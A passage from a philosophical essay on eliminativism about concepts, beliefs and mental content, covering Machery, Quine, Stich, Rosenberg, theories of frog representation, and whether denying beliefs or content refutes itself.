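Several commentators think Machery's standard would also rule out "algorithm", "nutrient" and even "representation", which cover varied classes too. Machery replies that psychologists do not try to build a general theory of representations, whereas they keep trying to build one of concepts. He thinks the word "concept" encourages them to keep trying, and that they neglect questions such as what happens when a prototype and a theory conflict.

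The third premise therefore depends on whether the word "concept" does harm. Nina Strohminger and Bradley Moore see no sign of it. Psychologists who argued over the nature of concepts produced the many experiments that Machery's own book describes. Machery concedes that his claim of harm is partly speculative, and it is the weakest point in his argument. Psychologists could study conflicts between prototypes and theories without giving up the word, and some already do.

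### How thoughts combine

People who can think about dogs and about violins can think about a dog that plays the violin, even if they have never seen one. James Hampton argues that psychologists need a general notion of a concept to say what people combine in such cases. People may draw on their idea of a typical dog, their memory of a violinist and some knowledge of what paws can do. Daniel Weiskopf adds that concepts can be combined freely, which distinguishes them from other stored information, such as the prototypes that the visual system may use only for seeing.

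Machery finds this requirement arbitrary. If some of our prototypes worked just like the others in sorting and reasoning but could combine with only a few of them, he thinks it would be wrong to deny that they were concepts. But his own survey of the research helps his critics. He reports that combination, unlike sorting, seems to involve a single process that uses prototypes, exemplars and theories. "Concept" is a convenient word for stating this finding because it covers all three.

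Georges Rey thinks Machery has overlooked what stays the same when people's knowledge changes. Someone whose prototype of a doctor is a man in a white coat can still understand the thought of a young woman doctor in a dark coat. Two people with different prototypes can also argue about doctors and still mean the same thing by "doctor". Eric Margolis and Stephen Laurence propose that a concept is a mental symbol, like a word, to which a prototype, exemplars and a theory may all be attached.

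Machery answers that philosophers and psychologists are studying different things. Philosophers want to know what enables a person to have beliefs about dogs, while psychologists want to know how she classifies things as dogs. If he is right, his argument does not apply to the components of beliefs. Even if psychologists stopped using "concept" for stored knowledge, the belief that dogs have fur could still have DOG as a component.

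### Emotions, weeds and kind dissolution

Paul Griffiths made a similar proposal about emotion in 1997. He divided emotions into three groups. Affect programs are fast, automatic responses with an evolutionary basis, such as fear of something that suddenly looms. Higher cognitive emotions, such as guilt over forgetting a friend's birthday, depend more on thought. The remaining emotions are social constructions, patterns of behavior that a culture sustains. Griffiths argued that very different mechanisms produce these states and that psychologists should not group them together.

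Scarantino thinks the case against "emotion" is stronger than the case against "concept", because nobody supposes that a flash of fear and a pang of guilt are parts of a larger emotion. Strohminger and Moore reply that most psychologists have not accepted even that emotion should be divided into several kinds. People feel fear and guilt whether or not "emotion" names one kind of thing.

This is why Ramsey calls such proposals kind dissolution, not eliminativism. He finds it ironic that people who object to grouping unlike things under one label should group their own view with the denial that beliefs exist. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy he contrasts them with instrumentalists, who may say that there are no Xs but that scientists should go on talking about them. Machery says that there are Xs and that scientists should stop. (Stich's early objection to classifying mental states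 by their content also left belief-like states in place.)

Tümkaya counts Machery's and Griffiths's proposals as applications of the eliminativists' original method. He sees the same method in recent work by Gough, who recommends dropping the word "mind" because its many uses cause confusion and stigma. But Machery avoids arguing that there are no concepts. He thinks inferring "there are no Xs" from a failed definition leads to disputes about reference, so he argues instead from what is useful to psychologists.

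Machery even defends the existence of concepts against people who deny it. Linda Smith and Larissa Samuelson suggested in 1997 that psychologists might have to give up concepts because people store no fixed body of knowledge that they retrieve by default. Their view is much closer to eliminativism about concepts than Machery's is. In reply, he cites an experiment by Lawrence Barsalou, which suggests that some knowledge, such as that skunks smell, comes to mind whatever the context. People took about as long to confirm that skunks smell after reading about a skunk under a willow as after reading about one that had stunk up the neighborhood. But they were slower to confirm that one can walk on a roof if the sentence they had read gave them no reason to think of it.

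The review *Doing without concepts by Edouard Machery* (2010) observes that Machery multiplies concepts more than he eliminates them. On his account, someone who seemed to have one concept of dogs has three, and all three are representations. Each stands for something, guides what she does, and can be wrong. Her prototype of a doctor may lead her to mistake a surgeon for a visitor, her memory of Rover may give him the wrong color, and her theory of a disease may name the wrong cause.

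Margolis and Laurence ask what makes a prototype and a theory both about dogs, given that the two can classify different animals as dogs. Machery replies that a representation of dogs can lead someone to mistake a wolf for a dog without referring to the wolf. Following Jerry Fodor, he suggests that prototypes, exemplars and theories may all refer to dogs because their retrieval is lawfully connected to the presence of dogs. His proposal for psychology thus assumes that brain states can be about things and can misrepresent them, which eliminativists about content deny.

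## Whether physical states can have content

Machery, Churchland and realists about beliefs all assume that a physical state can have content, whether it is a prototype that is about dogs, an activation vector that represents storms or a belief about rain. Road signs and printed sentences are physical, but they seem to get their content from the people who use them. Thoughts can't all get their content this way, because interpreting them would itself require thoughts with content. Philosophers who want to naturalize content therefore try to explain what makes a brain state about one thing and not another, without using words such as "means", "refers" or "true". Sceptics have argued in four main ways that this cannot be done, or that scientists can manage without content.

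### Quine's translator

In *Word and Object*, Quine (1960) imagines a linguist who wants to translate a language that no outsider has ever learned. A rabbit runs past, and a speaker says "Gavagai". The linguist guesses that this means "Rabbit" and tests the guess by asking "Gavagai?" in different situations. She also has to guess which of his replies, "Evet" or "Yok", means yes and which means no. To do this, she can repeat his own remarks back to him and see which reply he usually gives.

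Her evidence amounts to what Quine calls the stimulus meaning of the sentence, which consists of the stimulations that would prompt the speaker to assent to it and those that would prompt him to dissent from it. A stimulation prompts assent if he would dissent when asked before it and assent when asked again after it. Quine speaks of stimulations rather than rabbits because a convincing fake rabbit would also prompt assent.

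"Gavagai" has the same stimulus meaning as "Rabbit", but also as "Undetached rabbit part", since nobody ever sees a rabbit without seeing part of one. The linguist might point to an ear and then a foot and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. But to ask this, she must already have translated the speaker's word for "same". If she translates it as "belongs to the same animal as", the answer "yes" fits rabbit parts as well as rabbits. Quine concludes that two complete translation manuals could fit everything speakers are disposed to say and still conflict with each other, and that no further fact would make one of them correct.

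We find out much of what people believe by interpreting what they say, so the problem applies to beliefs as well as words. *The intentionality of observation* (1973) interprets Quine as holding that even all possible evidence would not settle whether two people believe or want the same thing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard van Orman Quine*, he thinks talk of meaning does not merit a place in an objective account of the world, but he does not dismiss it as nonsense.

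Quine thinks it inappropriate to look inside the speaker's head, because he is interested in the usage that speakers share. Someone who wants to naturalize content can also consider what causes a brain state, what it does and how it evolved. But these facts do not automatically settle whether the state represents rabbits or undetached rabbit parts, since whenever a rabbit causes something, its undetached parts are there too. We still need a theory of which facts matter and why.

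### Tree rings and truth

The number of rings in a tree trunk covaries with the tree's age, so a botanist can learn the age by counting them. But the rings are neither true nor false, even if a drought leaves too few of them and the botanist gets the age wrong.

This illustrates what Hutto and Myin call the hard problem of content. A review of *Radicalizing Enactivism* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes it as the challenge of explaining truth, reference and accuracy in naturalistic terms. Many theories of content start from the idea that one thing carries information about another if the two lawfully covary. Hutto and Myin object that this is not enough for one thing to mean the other. They conclude that the minds of simple animals have no content, and that content appears only in creatures with a public language. In *Evolving Enactivism*, they say that an advantage of this view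 is that it does not have to solve the hard problem for basic cognition.

In *The Hard Problem of Content*, Miłkowski (2015) replies that naturalistic theories solved the problem long ago, because the good ones never relied on covariance alone. He also accuses Hutto and Myin of a double standard, arguing that if they judged language as strictly as simple minds, they would have to accept content in both or deny it in both.

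A related worry is about where content could begin. People need intelligence to take part in a language, so if intelligence requires content, content cannot originate in language. Hutto avoids this circle by saying that a creature's intelligent behavior can be directed at things without having any content. His position is consistent, but it depends heavily on the difference between being directed at a fly and representing one.

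### What neuroscientists find in a rat

Rosenberg (2022), in *How to be an Eliminativist*, argues from neuroscience. A patient known as HM lost the ability to form many kinds of new belief after surgery destroyed his hippocampus, which led researchers to look there for how memory works. In rats they found place cells, which fire depending on where the animal is. By recording these and related cells, neuroscientists can tell where a rat is and which way it is heading, and predict which path it will choose. The rat's brain stores a route as the same sequence of firing that occurs when the rat travels it, compressed about a hundredfold in time and sometimes reversed.

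According to Rosenberg, this machinery does everything that a belief about its location was supposed to do for the rat. The explanation involves only which cells fire, in what order and how strongly. Human brains contain the same types of neuron in a similar arrangement, so he infers that they contain no beliefs either.

Neuroscientists do call these states representations. Rosenberg thinks they use the word in a special sense, which he takes from Nicholas Shea's book *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018). In this sense, an inner component represents something if it correlates with that thing or shares a structure with it, and this relation explains how the animal reliably succeeds at some task. Shea sets aside four features of ordinary thought: consciousness, justification, a role in giving reasons to other people, and a sentence-like structure. Rosenberg takes this as a tacit admission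 that neuroscience provides no foundation for folk psychology.

However, a state may have content even if a description of its workings never mentions it. For example, a description of the ink on a banknote can't show whether the note is genuine, because that also depends on who printed it. If content likewise depends on a state's relation to the animal's surroundings and history, we should not expect to find it in a record of firing cells. Even Rosenberg's neuroscientist can read the rat's position from such a record only because someone has matched the firing to places in the room.

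The four features that Shea sets aside distinguish beliefs from simpler representations. A state could lack all four and still misrepresent the rat's location. Rosenberg's evidence therefore counts more against rats having beliefs than against their brain states having content.

Rosenberg also has to explain why our own thoughts seem so obviously to be about things. He discusses an example from Terence Horgan and John Tienson, the string "dogs dogs dog dog dogs". It sounds like noise until the listener remembers that "dog" can be a verb meaning "follow", and then it becomes a sentence about dogs that other dogs follow. Horgan and Tienson think the listener's experience has acquired content, while Rosenberg thinks she merely has different mental images. He is right that no feeling, by itself, explains how a thought gets its content. But if the new images are images *of* dogs, he still has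 to explain away their content.

### Mrs T and President McKinley

In his early work, Stich asked whether content is a good way for scientists to classify mental states. His argument does not depend on whether anyone can naturalize content. *Some Evidence Against Narrow Causal Accounts of Belief*, a chapter of his 1983 book *From Folk Psychology to Cognitive Science*, describes Mrs T, who had worked for his family. As a young woman she had been shocked by the assassination of President William McKinley in 1901. In old age she gradually lost her memory. Some weeks before her death she could still say that McKinley was assassinated, but she could not say what an assassination is, whether assassinated people die, or whether she herself had died.

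Nearly everyone Stich asked said that Mrs. T no longer believed McKinley was assassinated. Suppose the disease had erased her other memories but left this one intact. The remaining state would have the same causal powers as before, and if she regained her knowledge of death and assassination, she would again infer that McKinley was dead. People would then have stopped ascribing the belief to her even though the state that once counted as the belief had not changed. There was also no particular moment at which she stopped having the belief.

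Stich explains these judgments in the next chapter, *A Content Theory of Belief*. When I say that someone believes that *p*, I am saying that she is in a state similar to the one that would normally lead *me* to say "*p*". The states may be similar in what they cause, in the other beliefs that surround them, or in what their terms refer to, and the context determines which similarity matters. Suppose a quiz show's producers do not want a child named Alice to win the grand prize. One may advise against asking her about Einstein's equation because "she knows that E = mc²". But if they needed someone to solve a physics problem, they would be unlikely to say that she knew it.

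Stich concluded that content is too vague, and too dependent on who is describing whom, to be useful in a science of behavior. He proposed the syntactic theory of mind instead. Computers manipulate symbols according to their form, whatever the symbols stand for. In an example Stich borrows from Fodor, a simulation of the Six Day War and a simulation of a chess game are identical once compiled, so a machine running either goes through the same steps. Psychologists might likewise map mental states onto formal objects and explain behavior by the rules for how those objects interact, without saying what any of the states is about. They could then say that Mrs T's state stayed the same throughout her illness.

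Stich claimed that such theories could capture more generalizations than theories that use content, but Egan argues in *What's Wrong with the Syntactic Theory of Mind* that this claim is unfounded. One difficulty is that a state's formal type depends on how it interacts with other states. Two people whose minds work a little differently may then have no states of exactly the same type, and psychologists would have to rely on judgments of similarity instead.

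Stich later accepted, in his replies to critics, that flourishing parts of psychology seem to use the commonsense notion of content, including research on how children come to understand other minds, and he found their success puzzling. He also pointed out that a scientist who modeled Mrs T's visual system would assign its states the same contents before and after her illness, because those contents depend on what the states track. Her case is therefore evidence against using commonsense content in science, but it is not evidence that her visual system represented nothing.

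### What a frog's state represents

A frog snaps at small dark things that move past it. In 1959 Jerome Lettvin and his colleagues reported that certain nerve fibers from the frog's eye respond strongly to such things. Let *r* be the brain state that these things cause and that triggers the snap. In a pond, most small dark moving things are flies or other insects, but a frog will also snap at a dark pellet tossed past it. If we can say what *r* represents, we can say whether the frog makes a mistake when it snaps at the pellet.

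On an informational theory, a state represents what it carries information about. Fred Dretske gave a classic definition of information in 1981. In a simplified form, *r* carries the information that there is an F if the probability that there is an F, given *r*, is 1:

P(F | r) = 1

Suppose 90 of every 100 things that cause *r* are flies and 10 are pellets. The probability of a fly, given *r*, is 0.9, so *r* does not carry the information that there is a fly. The probability of a fly or a pellet is 1. If content were only information, *r* would represent "fly or pellet", and the frog that snaps at a pellet would be right. Anything else that caused *r* would become part of its content too. This is called the disjunction problem, and Dretske added conditions to deal with it.

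Fodor proposed a different solution. Flies cause *r* only because they are small, dark and moving. If small dark moving things no longer caused *r*, neither would flies. But if flies turned pale and stopped causing *r*, other small dark moving things would still cause it. Fodor held that a state represents the cause on which its other causes depend in this one-way fashion. On this view *r* represents small dark moving things, and the frog is right about the pellet. It would be wrong if an electrode triggered *r* when nothing was in view. But small dark moving things themselves cause *r* only by producing a certain pattern on the retina, so the same reasoning suggests that *r* represents the pattern. Hardly anything outside the frog could then fool it, which leaves little room for error, the thing informational theories have most difficulty explaining.

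Teleological theories explain error by appealing to biological functions. A heart makes a noise and pumps blood, but only pumping is its function, because pumping is what helped ancestral animals survive. A heart can fail to pump, and a state with a function can similarly fail to perform it.

On Ruth Millikan's account, a state represents the condition that had to hold for the mechanisms that use it to do their job in the way that led natural selection to preserve them. Snapping helped the frog's ancestors when the thing they caught was food, so *r* represents food, and the frog is wrong about the pellet. On Karen Neander's account, a sensory state represents what the system that produces it has the function of responding to. Natural selection preserved frogs whose visual systems responded to small dark moving things, so *r* represents such things, and the frog is right about the pellet.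 A brain-damaged frog that snapped at a snail would still be wrong.

Shea's theory belongs partly to this family. It covers tasks that natural selection has shaped, but also tasks that an animal has learned or that help it to persist. A correlation gives a state its content if the correlation explains the animal's success at such a task. Since frogs benefit from swallowing insects, the relevant correlation seems to be the one with food.

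The hardest problem for teleological theories is Fodor's objection that natural selection cannot determine whether the frog represents food or small dark moving things. In the frog's evolutionary past, nearly every frog that caught small dark moving things caught food with the same snaps. Millikan and Neander each offer a principled way to choose between the two contents, but they choose differently, and further facts about frogs seem unlikely to show who is right.

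On a structural theory, a set of inner states represents a set of things if relations among the states mirror relations among the things and the animal relies on the mirroring. A street map represents a town in this way. A single state like *r* has too little structure to mirror anything, but it occurs in a part of the frog's brain where neighboring points correspond to neighboring directions in space. Activity at each point makes the frog strike in a particular direction, so the activity represents that direction. In the 1940s Roger Sperry rotated frogs' eyes by 180 degrees. When he held a lure above the frogs, they struck downward, and they never learned to correct the error. On the structural theory, these frogs were wrong about where the lure was.

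Rosenberg denies that place cells map a room in any sense, because they don't physically resemble it. But if the order in which they fire matches the order of places along a route, they have the kind of likeness that a structural theory of content requires.

Such likenesses are too easy to find. The points in the frog's brain also mirror the squares of a suitably stretched chessboard, but they don't represent the chessboard. We can exclude the chessboard by asking what the frog uses the mirroring for, but that appeals to causes or functions, and the earlier problems return. The structure also doesn't settle whether the frog represents a fly, food or a small dark thing in a given direction, since all three are in the same place.

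### Indefinite content or none

| Theory | What *r* represents | Is snapping at a pellet a mistake? | Is snapping a mistake if an electrode triggers *r* and nothing is there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect correlation alone | Whatever always accompanies *r* | No | No |
| Fodor | A small dark moving thing | No | Yes |
| Millikan | Food | Yes | Yes |
| Neander | A small dark moving thing | No | Yes |
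| Structural theory | Something in a certain direction | No | Yes |

The disagreement over the pellet need not mean that *r* has no content. Except for perfect correlation, which leaves no room for error, the theories agree about the electrode. They also agree that *r* concerns something in front of the frog at that moment. To describe this content in English, we have to choose between "fly", "food" and "small dark thing". A frog can live its whole life without needing to distinguish them, so there may be no right choice. In that case, *r* would still have content, but it would be less definite than that of any English that-clause.

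Stich came to a similar view about dogs. When Fido chases a squirrel and barks at the foot of an oak, we naturally say he believes the squirrel is up the tree. This no longer sounds right once someone points out that Fido would bark just the same at a machine that looked and smelled like a squirrel, and that he may not know squirrels are animals. Stich concluded that saying Fido has this belief is true in some conversations and false in others, because it means only that Fido's state is similar enough to one of ours.

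Quine's indeterminacy would be more damaging, because he thinks rival translations of a sentence need not be even loosely equivalent. But he adds that the more directly a sentence is linked to stimulation, the less drastically its translations can diverge. The frog's state is linked to stimulation about as directly as a state can be. If Quine is right, the worst indeterminacy affects theoretical sentences and abstract beliefs, which are also the hardest cases for the naturalistic theories.

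Indefiniteness matters when an explanation depends on a distinction that the content doesn't make. Nobody could correctly explain a frog's snap by saying that the frog was after food *rather than* small dark things. But most explanations in folk psychology need only coarser distinctions. In Rosenberg's own example, the belief that Paris is the capital of France has different effects from the belief that 2 is the only even prime, and the two beliefs have different contents on any plausible theory.

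Hutto and Myin could grant all this and still deny that *r* has content. A heart that fails to pump has not misrepresented anything, and perhaps a frog that snaps at a pellet has merely failed to eat. But *r*, unlike a heartbeat, guides the tongue to a place, and the frog misses when *r* does not match the fly's location. For a state this simple, being inaccurate seems to involve no more than a mismatch that explains the failure. If Hutto and Myin want content to include the truth and reference that sentences have, the frog does lack it, but then much of the disagreement is about how much the word "content" should cover.

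### How strong the case against content is

Veit (2022), in *Revisiting the Intentionality All-Stars*, defends the most extreme position, that nothing has content, not even public language. The Churchlands' denial of beliefs does not commit them to this view, which Veit thinks philosophers have neglected. He cites Peter Godfrey-Smith's recollection that a naturalistic theory of content seemed close in the 1980s, but that by 2006 many people were quietly wondering whether the sceptics had been right. Veit says that after decades of failure we should treat the denial of content as the default and ask anyone with a new strategy to show that it is worth trying.

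He also thinks that philosophers cling to content partly because they fear that if they could not naturalize it, they would have to concede that science cannot explain the mind and that we can understand the mind only from the first-person point of view. But if there is no content, science has not failed to explain it.

Dennett has compared Rosenberg to Antoine Magnan, who is famous for arguing that bees cannot fly, given the laws of air resistance. Veit answers that scientists have often overturned what seemed obvious, so the obviousness of content doesn't guarantee that anyone will be able to naturalize it. That is fair, but the long record of failure to naturalize content is weaker evidence than he suggests. Stich observes in *What Is a Theory of Mental Representation?* that philosophers mostly look for necessary and sufficient conditions for having a given content and test them against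 counterexamples, but that psychologists have found no such conditions for any everyday concept they have studied. There are birds even if "bird" resists definition, so the failure to define "content" is weak evidence that content doesn't exist.

Devitt (1990), in *Transcendentalism about Content*, opposes Paul Boghossian's argument that denying content is incoherent, and treats the question as empirical. He thinks eliminativists need a very strong argument, because talk of content is central to many scientific theories as well as to common sense. They must also offer a different way to describe, explain and predict what people think and say. He judged that nobody had come close to providing either, and that the evidence favored realism about content "strongly, but not conclusively". But he thought realists should be very worried about how hard it was to naturalize truth and reference.

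Neuroscientists have since partly met the second demand, at least for rats finding their way around. Veit also sees promise in the psychologist J. J. Gibson's notion of affordances, the opportunities for action that an environment offers an animal, such as a branch to perch on. It is much less clear how either approach would explain why a woman who misreads a timetable arrives an hour after her train has left. The usual explanation is that the timetable gave one time and she believed another. Eliminativists about content need an explanation at least as good that makes neither claim, and until they have one, Devitt's verdict still seems right.

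## Whether eliminativism refutes itself

Devitt thinks evidence should decide whether content exists. Other philosophers think realists don't need evidence, because nobody can deny beliefs or content without relying on them. If these philosophers are right, eliminativism fails whatever neuroscientists discover.

### The simple argument

1. The eliminativist sincerely says, "There are no beliefs."
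2. Anyone who sincerely says something believes it.
3. So the eliminativist believes that there are no beliefs.
4. So there is at least one belief, and what she says is false.

Asserting "There are no beliefs" is supposed to be self-defeating, much as "Nobody in this room is speaking" is often true but never when someone in the room says it aloud. The sentence "There are no beliefs" does not itself contain a contradiction, and it was presumably true before there were any animals.

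Devitt replies that the argument begs the question. The eliminativist thinks that when people, including herself, speak sincerely, something other than a belief is at work in their brains. She will therefore reject step 2, and her critics need to defend it without assuming that there are beliefs.

Churchland denies beliefs but keeps content, so he could also say that his brain represents minds as containing no beliefs, and that this state, which is nothing like a sentence, led him to write his paper. The argument is more awkward for people who deny content altogether, because they can't say that anything in their heads represents minds at all.

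In *Saving Belief* (1987), Lynne Rudder Baker used the name "cognitive suicide" for the charge that eliminativism refutes itself. She argued that if nobody believes anything, then nobody can accept any theory, including eliminativism, for good reasons. It would also be unclear what distinguishes an assertion from mere noise, or a mistake from a lie.

Devitt thinks much of this shows at most that eliminativism is implausible, and that Baker slides from there to the claim that it is incoherent. The difference matters because, if eliminativists merely lack an account of assertion, someone may supply one later, but no discovery could make a contradictory theory true.

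### Vital spirit

Churchland answered the simple argument in 1981 with a parody. Vitalists held that a living body differs from a corpse because it contains vital spirit. Churchland imagines a vitalist who says that anyone who denies this refutes himself. If the denial were true, the speaker would have no vital spirit, so he would be dead and his words would be meaningless noise. This argument assumes the vitalist's theory of life, which the opponent rejects. The opponent agrees that he is alive but denies that vital spirit keeps him alive.

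Biologists can now explain what keeps a body alive, but the vitalist's argument was just as bad in 1800, when nobody had a good alternative to vital spirit. The lack of an alternative gave people some reason to accept vital spirit, but it didn't make denying it incoherent. Likewise, eliminativism isn't made incoherent by the fact that no eliminativist can explain what makes an utterance an assertion.

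The parallel with vitalism also fails because vitalism was never a theory of making claims, citing evidence or accusing people of error, so its opponents could reject vital spirit and go on doing all three. The usual account of these activities relies on content. An eliminativist who rejects content therefore needs another account of what she is doing when she argues, and she can't put it off as comfortably as vitalism's opponents could put off explaining life.

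### Boghossian's dilemma

In *The Status of Content*, Boghossian (1990) tries to find a contradiction in eliminativism without assuming that the eliminativist has beliefs. He argues that the best arguments against mental content do not depend on anything peculiar to minds, so they count equally against the content of sentences. An eliminativist about content must therefore deny that sentences have truth conditions. A sentence's truth condition is what has to be the case for it to be true. For the German sentence "Es regnet", it is that it is raining.

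Boghossian then asks what the eliminativist can say about sentences that ascribe truth conditions, such as "'Es regnet' has the truth condition that it is raining". One option is an error thesis, on which all such sentences are false, just as "She is a witch" is false of everyone. The other is a non-factualist view, on which they do not purport to state facts. A. J. Ayer held such a view about ethics. He thought that someone who says "You acted wrongly in stealing that money" states only that you stole it, and expresses disapproval, as if she had said "You stole that money" in a tone of horror.

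Both possibilities involve truth, and philosophers disagree about what the word "true" does. On the deflationary view, to call a sentence true is only to assert it. The word is still useful because it lets us endorse a sentence without repeating it. Someone who has forgotten what Goldbach's Conjecture says can still endorse it by saying "Goldbach's Conjecture is true", and someone who trusts a witness can say "Everything she told the court is true" without going through the testimony. On the rival view, truth is a real property that a sentence has because of how its parts relate to the world, and it can help explain, for example, why people who act on true sentences tend to succeed. Boghossian calls truth in this sense "robust".

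His argument against the error thesis goes roughly as follows.

1. Every sentence that ascribes a truth condition is false.
2. A sentence is false only if it has a truth condition that the world does not meet.
3. So sentences that ascribe truth conditions have truth conditions themselves.
4. But if every ascription of a truth condition is false, no sentence has a truth condition.

Steps 3 and 4 contradict each other.

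Devitt answers that the argument equivocates between two senses of "false". The eliminativist denies that any sentence has a *robust* truth condition. If she calls the ascriptions false, she means this in the deflationary sense, in which "'Es regnet' has a robust truth condition" is false simply because "Es regnet" has no robust truth condition. Step 2 does not hold for this sense of "false". According to Devitt and Rey's *Transcending Transcendentalism* (1991), Boghossian conceded the point at the end of his reply to Devitt.

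He still held that the eliminativist must count content ascriptions as robustly false. Devitt and Rey ask why someone who thinks that nothing is robustly false would ever say this. Her denial that anything is robustly true doesn't imply that content ascriptions are robustly false, because a thing can be neither, as a stone is.

Boghossian had tried to block this kind of reply by insisting that "true" has only one sense, and that a philosopher who used both a robust and a deflationary sense would "merely … pun on the word 'truth'". Devitt calls this pointless legislation about words. To avoid ambiguity, the eliminativist can write "r-true" for the robust notion and "d-true" for the deflationary one, and say that nothing is r-true.

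### Whether "true" names a property

Boghossian's argument against non-factualism is harder to follow. The clearest account of it is by the philosopher Crispin Wright, in *Eliminative Materialism: Going Concern or Passing Fancy?* (1993). A non-factualist about content makes two claims:

- The predicate "has the truth condition that it is raining" does not refer to a property.
- Sentences that contain this predicate do not have truth conditions.

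Boghossian draws opposite conclusions from these claims. Whether the sentence "Es regnet" is true depends partly on its truth condition. If having that truth condition is not a real feature of the sentence, we could list all its real features, and everything about the weather, without settling whether it is true. So the first claim seems to imply that "true" does not refer to a property.

The second claim seems to require that it does. On the deflationary view, any meaningful declarative sentence can be true or false, because calling a sentence true only repeats it. So someone who says that a whole class of such sentences lacks truth conditions must mean something richer by "true", a property that sentences can fail to have.

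Devitt and Rey think the argument's last step is mistaken. The non-factualist needs a demanding notion of truth to say that the sentences lack it, but she need not grant that any such property exists. An atheist who says that nothing is divine means something demanding by "divine" without admitting that divinity exists. I think this fully answers the charge of contradiction.

Wright offers a different way out, in which a non-factualist could keep "true" for sentences that describe reality and use "correct" for sentences that merely meet the standards of their subject. Wright argues that a contradiction arises only if statements about which sentences are true, and which are merely correct, must themselves be true. The non-factualist has to reject this anyway, because such statements concern the content of sentences, so she can hold that they are never more than correct.

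But then non-factualism is itself at most correct. Wright suspects that, however impressive the arguments for it, it would lack a kind of cogency that opinions about what is funny lack and other opinions have. This is a serious problem for someone who thinks that physics is true and talk about content is merely correct. An eliminativist who denies that any claim is robustly true avoids the problem, since for her "There are electrons" and "There is no content" have the same standing. However, she can no longer say that physics succeeds because it is robustly true.

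### A word for what is wrong with a sentence

Devitt thinks the eliminativist can do without truth altogether. She could be what he calls austere, and refuse to call any sentence true or false in any sense. She could still say that there are no witches, but she would not add that "There are witches" is false. (Karl Popper came close to this practice before he learned of Alfred Tarski's work on truth.)

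She would still want to say what is wrong with "There are witches". Devitt suggests a placeholder, "B", which we can read as short for "bad". Her error thesis about witches would then be that all sentences of the form "x is a witch" are B, and her error thesis about content that all sentences of the form "S has truth condition p" are B. On some theories of language, "B" might mean "disconfirmed". Even an eliminativist who accepts deflationary truth needs a word like "B". If she calls "She is a witch" false in the deflationary sense, she says only that the woman is not a witch, and doesn't say how the sentence differs from those of a good science.

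"B" has no meaning until someone supplies the theory behind it. Devitt concedes that this theory is part of the alternative account that eliminativists still have to give. He and Rey mention two attempts at it, Quine's behaviorist account of language and Churchland's "state space" semantics, which builds on his activation vectors. Devitt and Rey think that stating eliminativism consistently is trivial compared with describing, in the new terms, what people do and say every day.

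### What the new vocabulary must distinguish

Assertion has to differ from noise, but eliminativists cannot use Paul Grice's well-known account of the difference, because it relies on beliefs and intentions. On that account, a speaker who says something means that it is raining if she intends her audience to believe that it is raining, to recognize this intention, and to form the belief because they recognize it.

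Parent (2022), in *Eliminativism and Reading One's Own Mind*, offers eliminativists a substitute. A person "upholds" a sentence if she is disposed to utter it under Normal conditions, and "affirms" it if she actually does so. Parent takes this technical sense of "Normal" from Millikan. Normal conditions are those that explain why people go on using the sentence, and they need not be common. Most sperm never fertilize an egg, but fertilization explains why animals go on producing them. Similarly, people go on saying "A cat is on the mat" because hearers can use the utterance as they would a thermometer reading. Lies, slips of the tongue and actors' lines do not count as affirmations.

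Rosenberg uses signaling games to explain how such useful noises could arise without any intentions. David Lewis introduced these games in 1969, and Brian Skyrms later combined them with Darwinian selection. Suppose either a leopard or an eagle is coming, with equal probability. One animal can see which it is and has two calls it can make. A second animal can only hear the calls. It can climb a tree, which saves them both only from a leopard, or hide in a bush, which saves them both only from an eagle.

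Animals that call and respond at random survive half the time. If successful combinations spread, through learning or natural selection, the population can end up with one call for each predator, and then the animals always survive. Which call goes with which predator is an accident, as in a human convention. Skyrms used proofs and computer simulations to show that this kind of signaling can emerge even among microorganisms.

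This answers Grice's account for simple signals, but people constantly produce new sentences, which have no history to explain their use. An eliminativist would have to look instead at the history of the words and of the ways people combine them, and then say what each word contributes without saying what it refers to. Rosenberg hopes that eliminativists will do this by describing the selected effects of words, but he does not yet have such a description.

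Evidence has to differ from coincidence. In part this is easy, because a falling barometer makes rain more likely whether or not anyone has beliefs:

P(rain | barometer falls) > P(rain)

It is harder to say why recordings from a rat's brain are evidence *for the theory* that there are no beliefs. The ordinary answer is that the theory, if true, would explain the recordings. An eliminativist might say instead that scientists who respond to the recordings by affirming the theory are following a procedure that has usually led to good predictions. This is a reasonable start on answering Baker's question about good reasons, although a prediction can itself be right or wrong.

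An account of error has to distinguish being mistaken from merely differing from others. If one group affirms "The earth moves" and another affirms "The earth stands still", their dispositions differ, but a disposition is not mistaken. Parent accepts this. On his account, a community may correct a speaker, and others may correct that correction, but these corrections are only further events. This is a particular problem for eliminativists, since nearly everyone would correct someone who said that there are no beliefs. A deflationary view of truth lets the eliminativist describe this as an error by saying that most people uphold "There are beliefs" and that there are no beliefs. But to describe the errors of people who speak another language in this way, she has to translate what they say, and a good translation is ordinarily one that preserves content.

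Finally, good theories have to differ from bad ones. Rosenberg admits that deflationary truth is little help with this. He wants to say that neuroscience is better than folk psychology in a way that explains its better predictions, but calling neuroscience true in the deflationary sense only restates its claims. He therefore proposes that successful theories share some real but still unknown property, which he calls being "eurt" ("true" backwards). Theories that predict poorly and never improve are "eslaf" ("false" backwards).

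Rosenberg's other defense against Boghossian is that nobody understands truth well enough to base a decisive objection on it. He points to the liar paradox, in which the sentence "This sentence is false" is false if it is true and true if it is false. The paradox shows that something is wrong with our ordinary principles about truth, but it gives us much less reason to doubt that "Es regnet" has a truth condition, since that sentence does not refer to itself or mention truth.

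### Representation under another name

Being eurt is supposed to explain why a theory predicts well, so it can't simply be predicting well. The obvious reason a street map gets people to the station is that the streets are arranged as the map shows. If eurt theories succeed for a similar reason, they represent the world, and Rosenberg has only renamed content. He says he would gladly adopt a coherent account of truth if philosophers found one.

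The same suspicion applies to the signals. If the first animal gives the leopard call when there is only a shadow, the second climbs a tree for nothing. The call normally goes with leopards and guides what the hearer does, and this time it has misled the hearer. That is very close to standing for a leopard and being wrong about it. The suspicion also applies to Parent's Normal conditions, because Millikan uses them to say what signals represent, while Parent's eliminativist keeps them but declines to call them content.

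The eliminativist's best answer is that two things can do the same job without being the same thing. Oxygen took over phlogiston's job, for example, but it was not phlogiston. The successor to content might differ from content in important ways. A signal may fit the world only to some degree and only relative to a task, whereas a belief is true or false whatever anyone does with it. Churchland's vectors can be nearer to or farther from a prototype, but nobody can translate them into that-clauses. And the leopard call does not settle whether the animal is reporting a leopard or telling others to climb.

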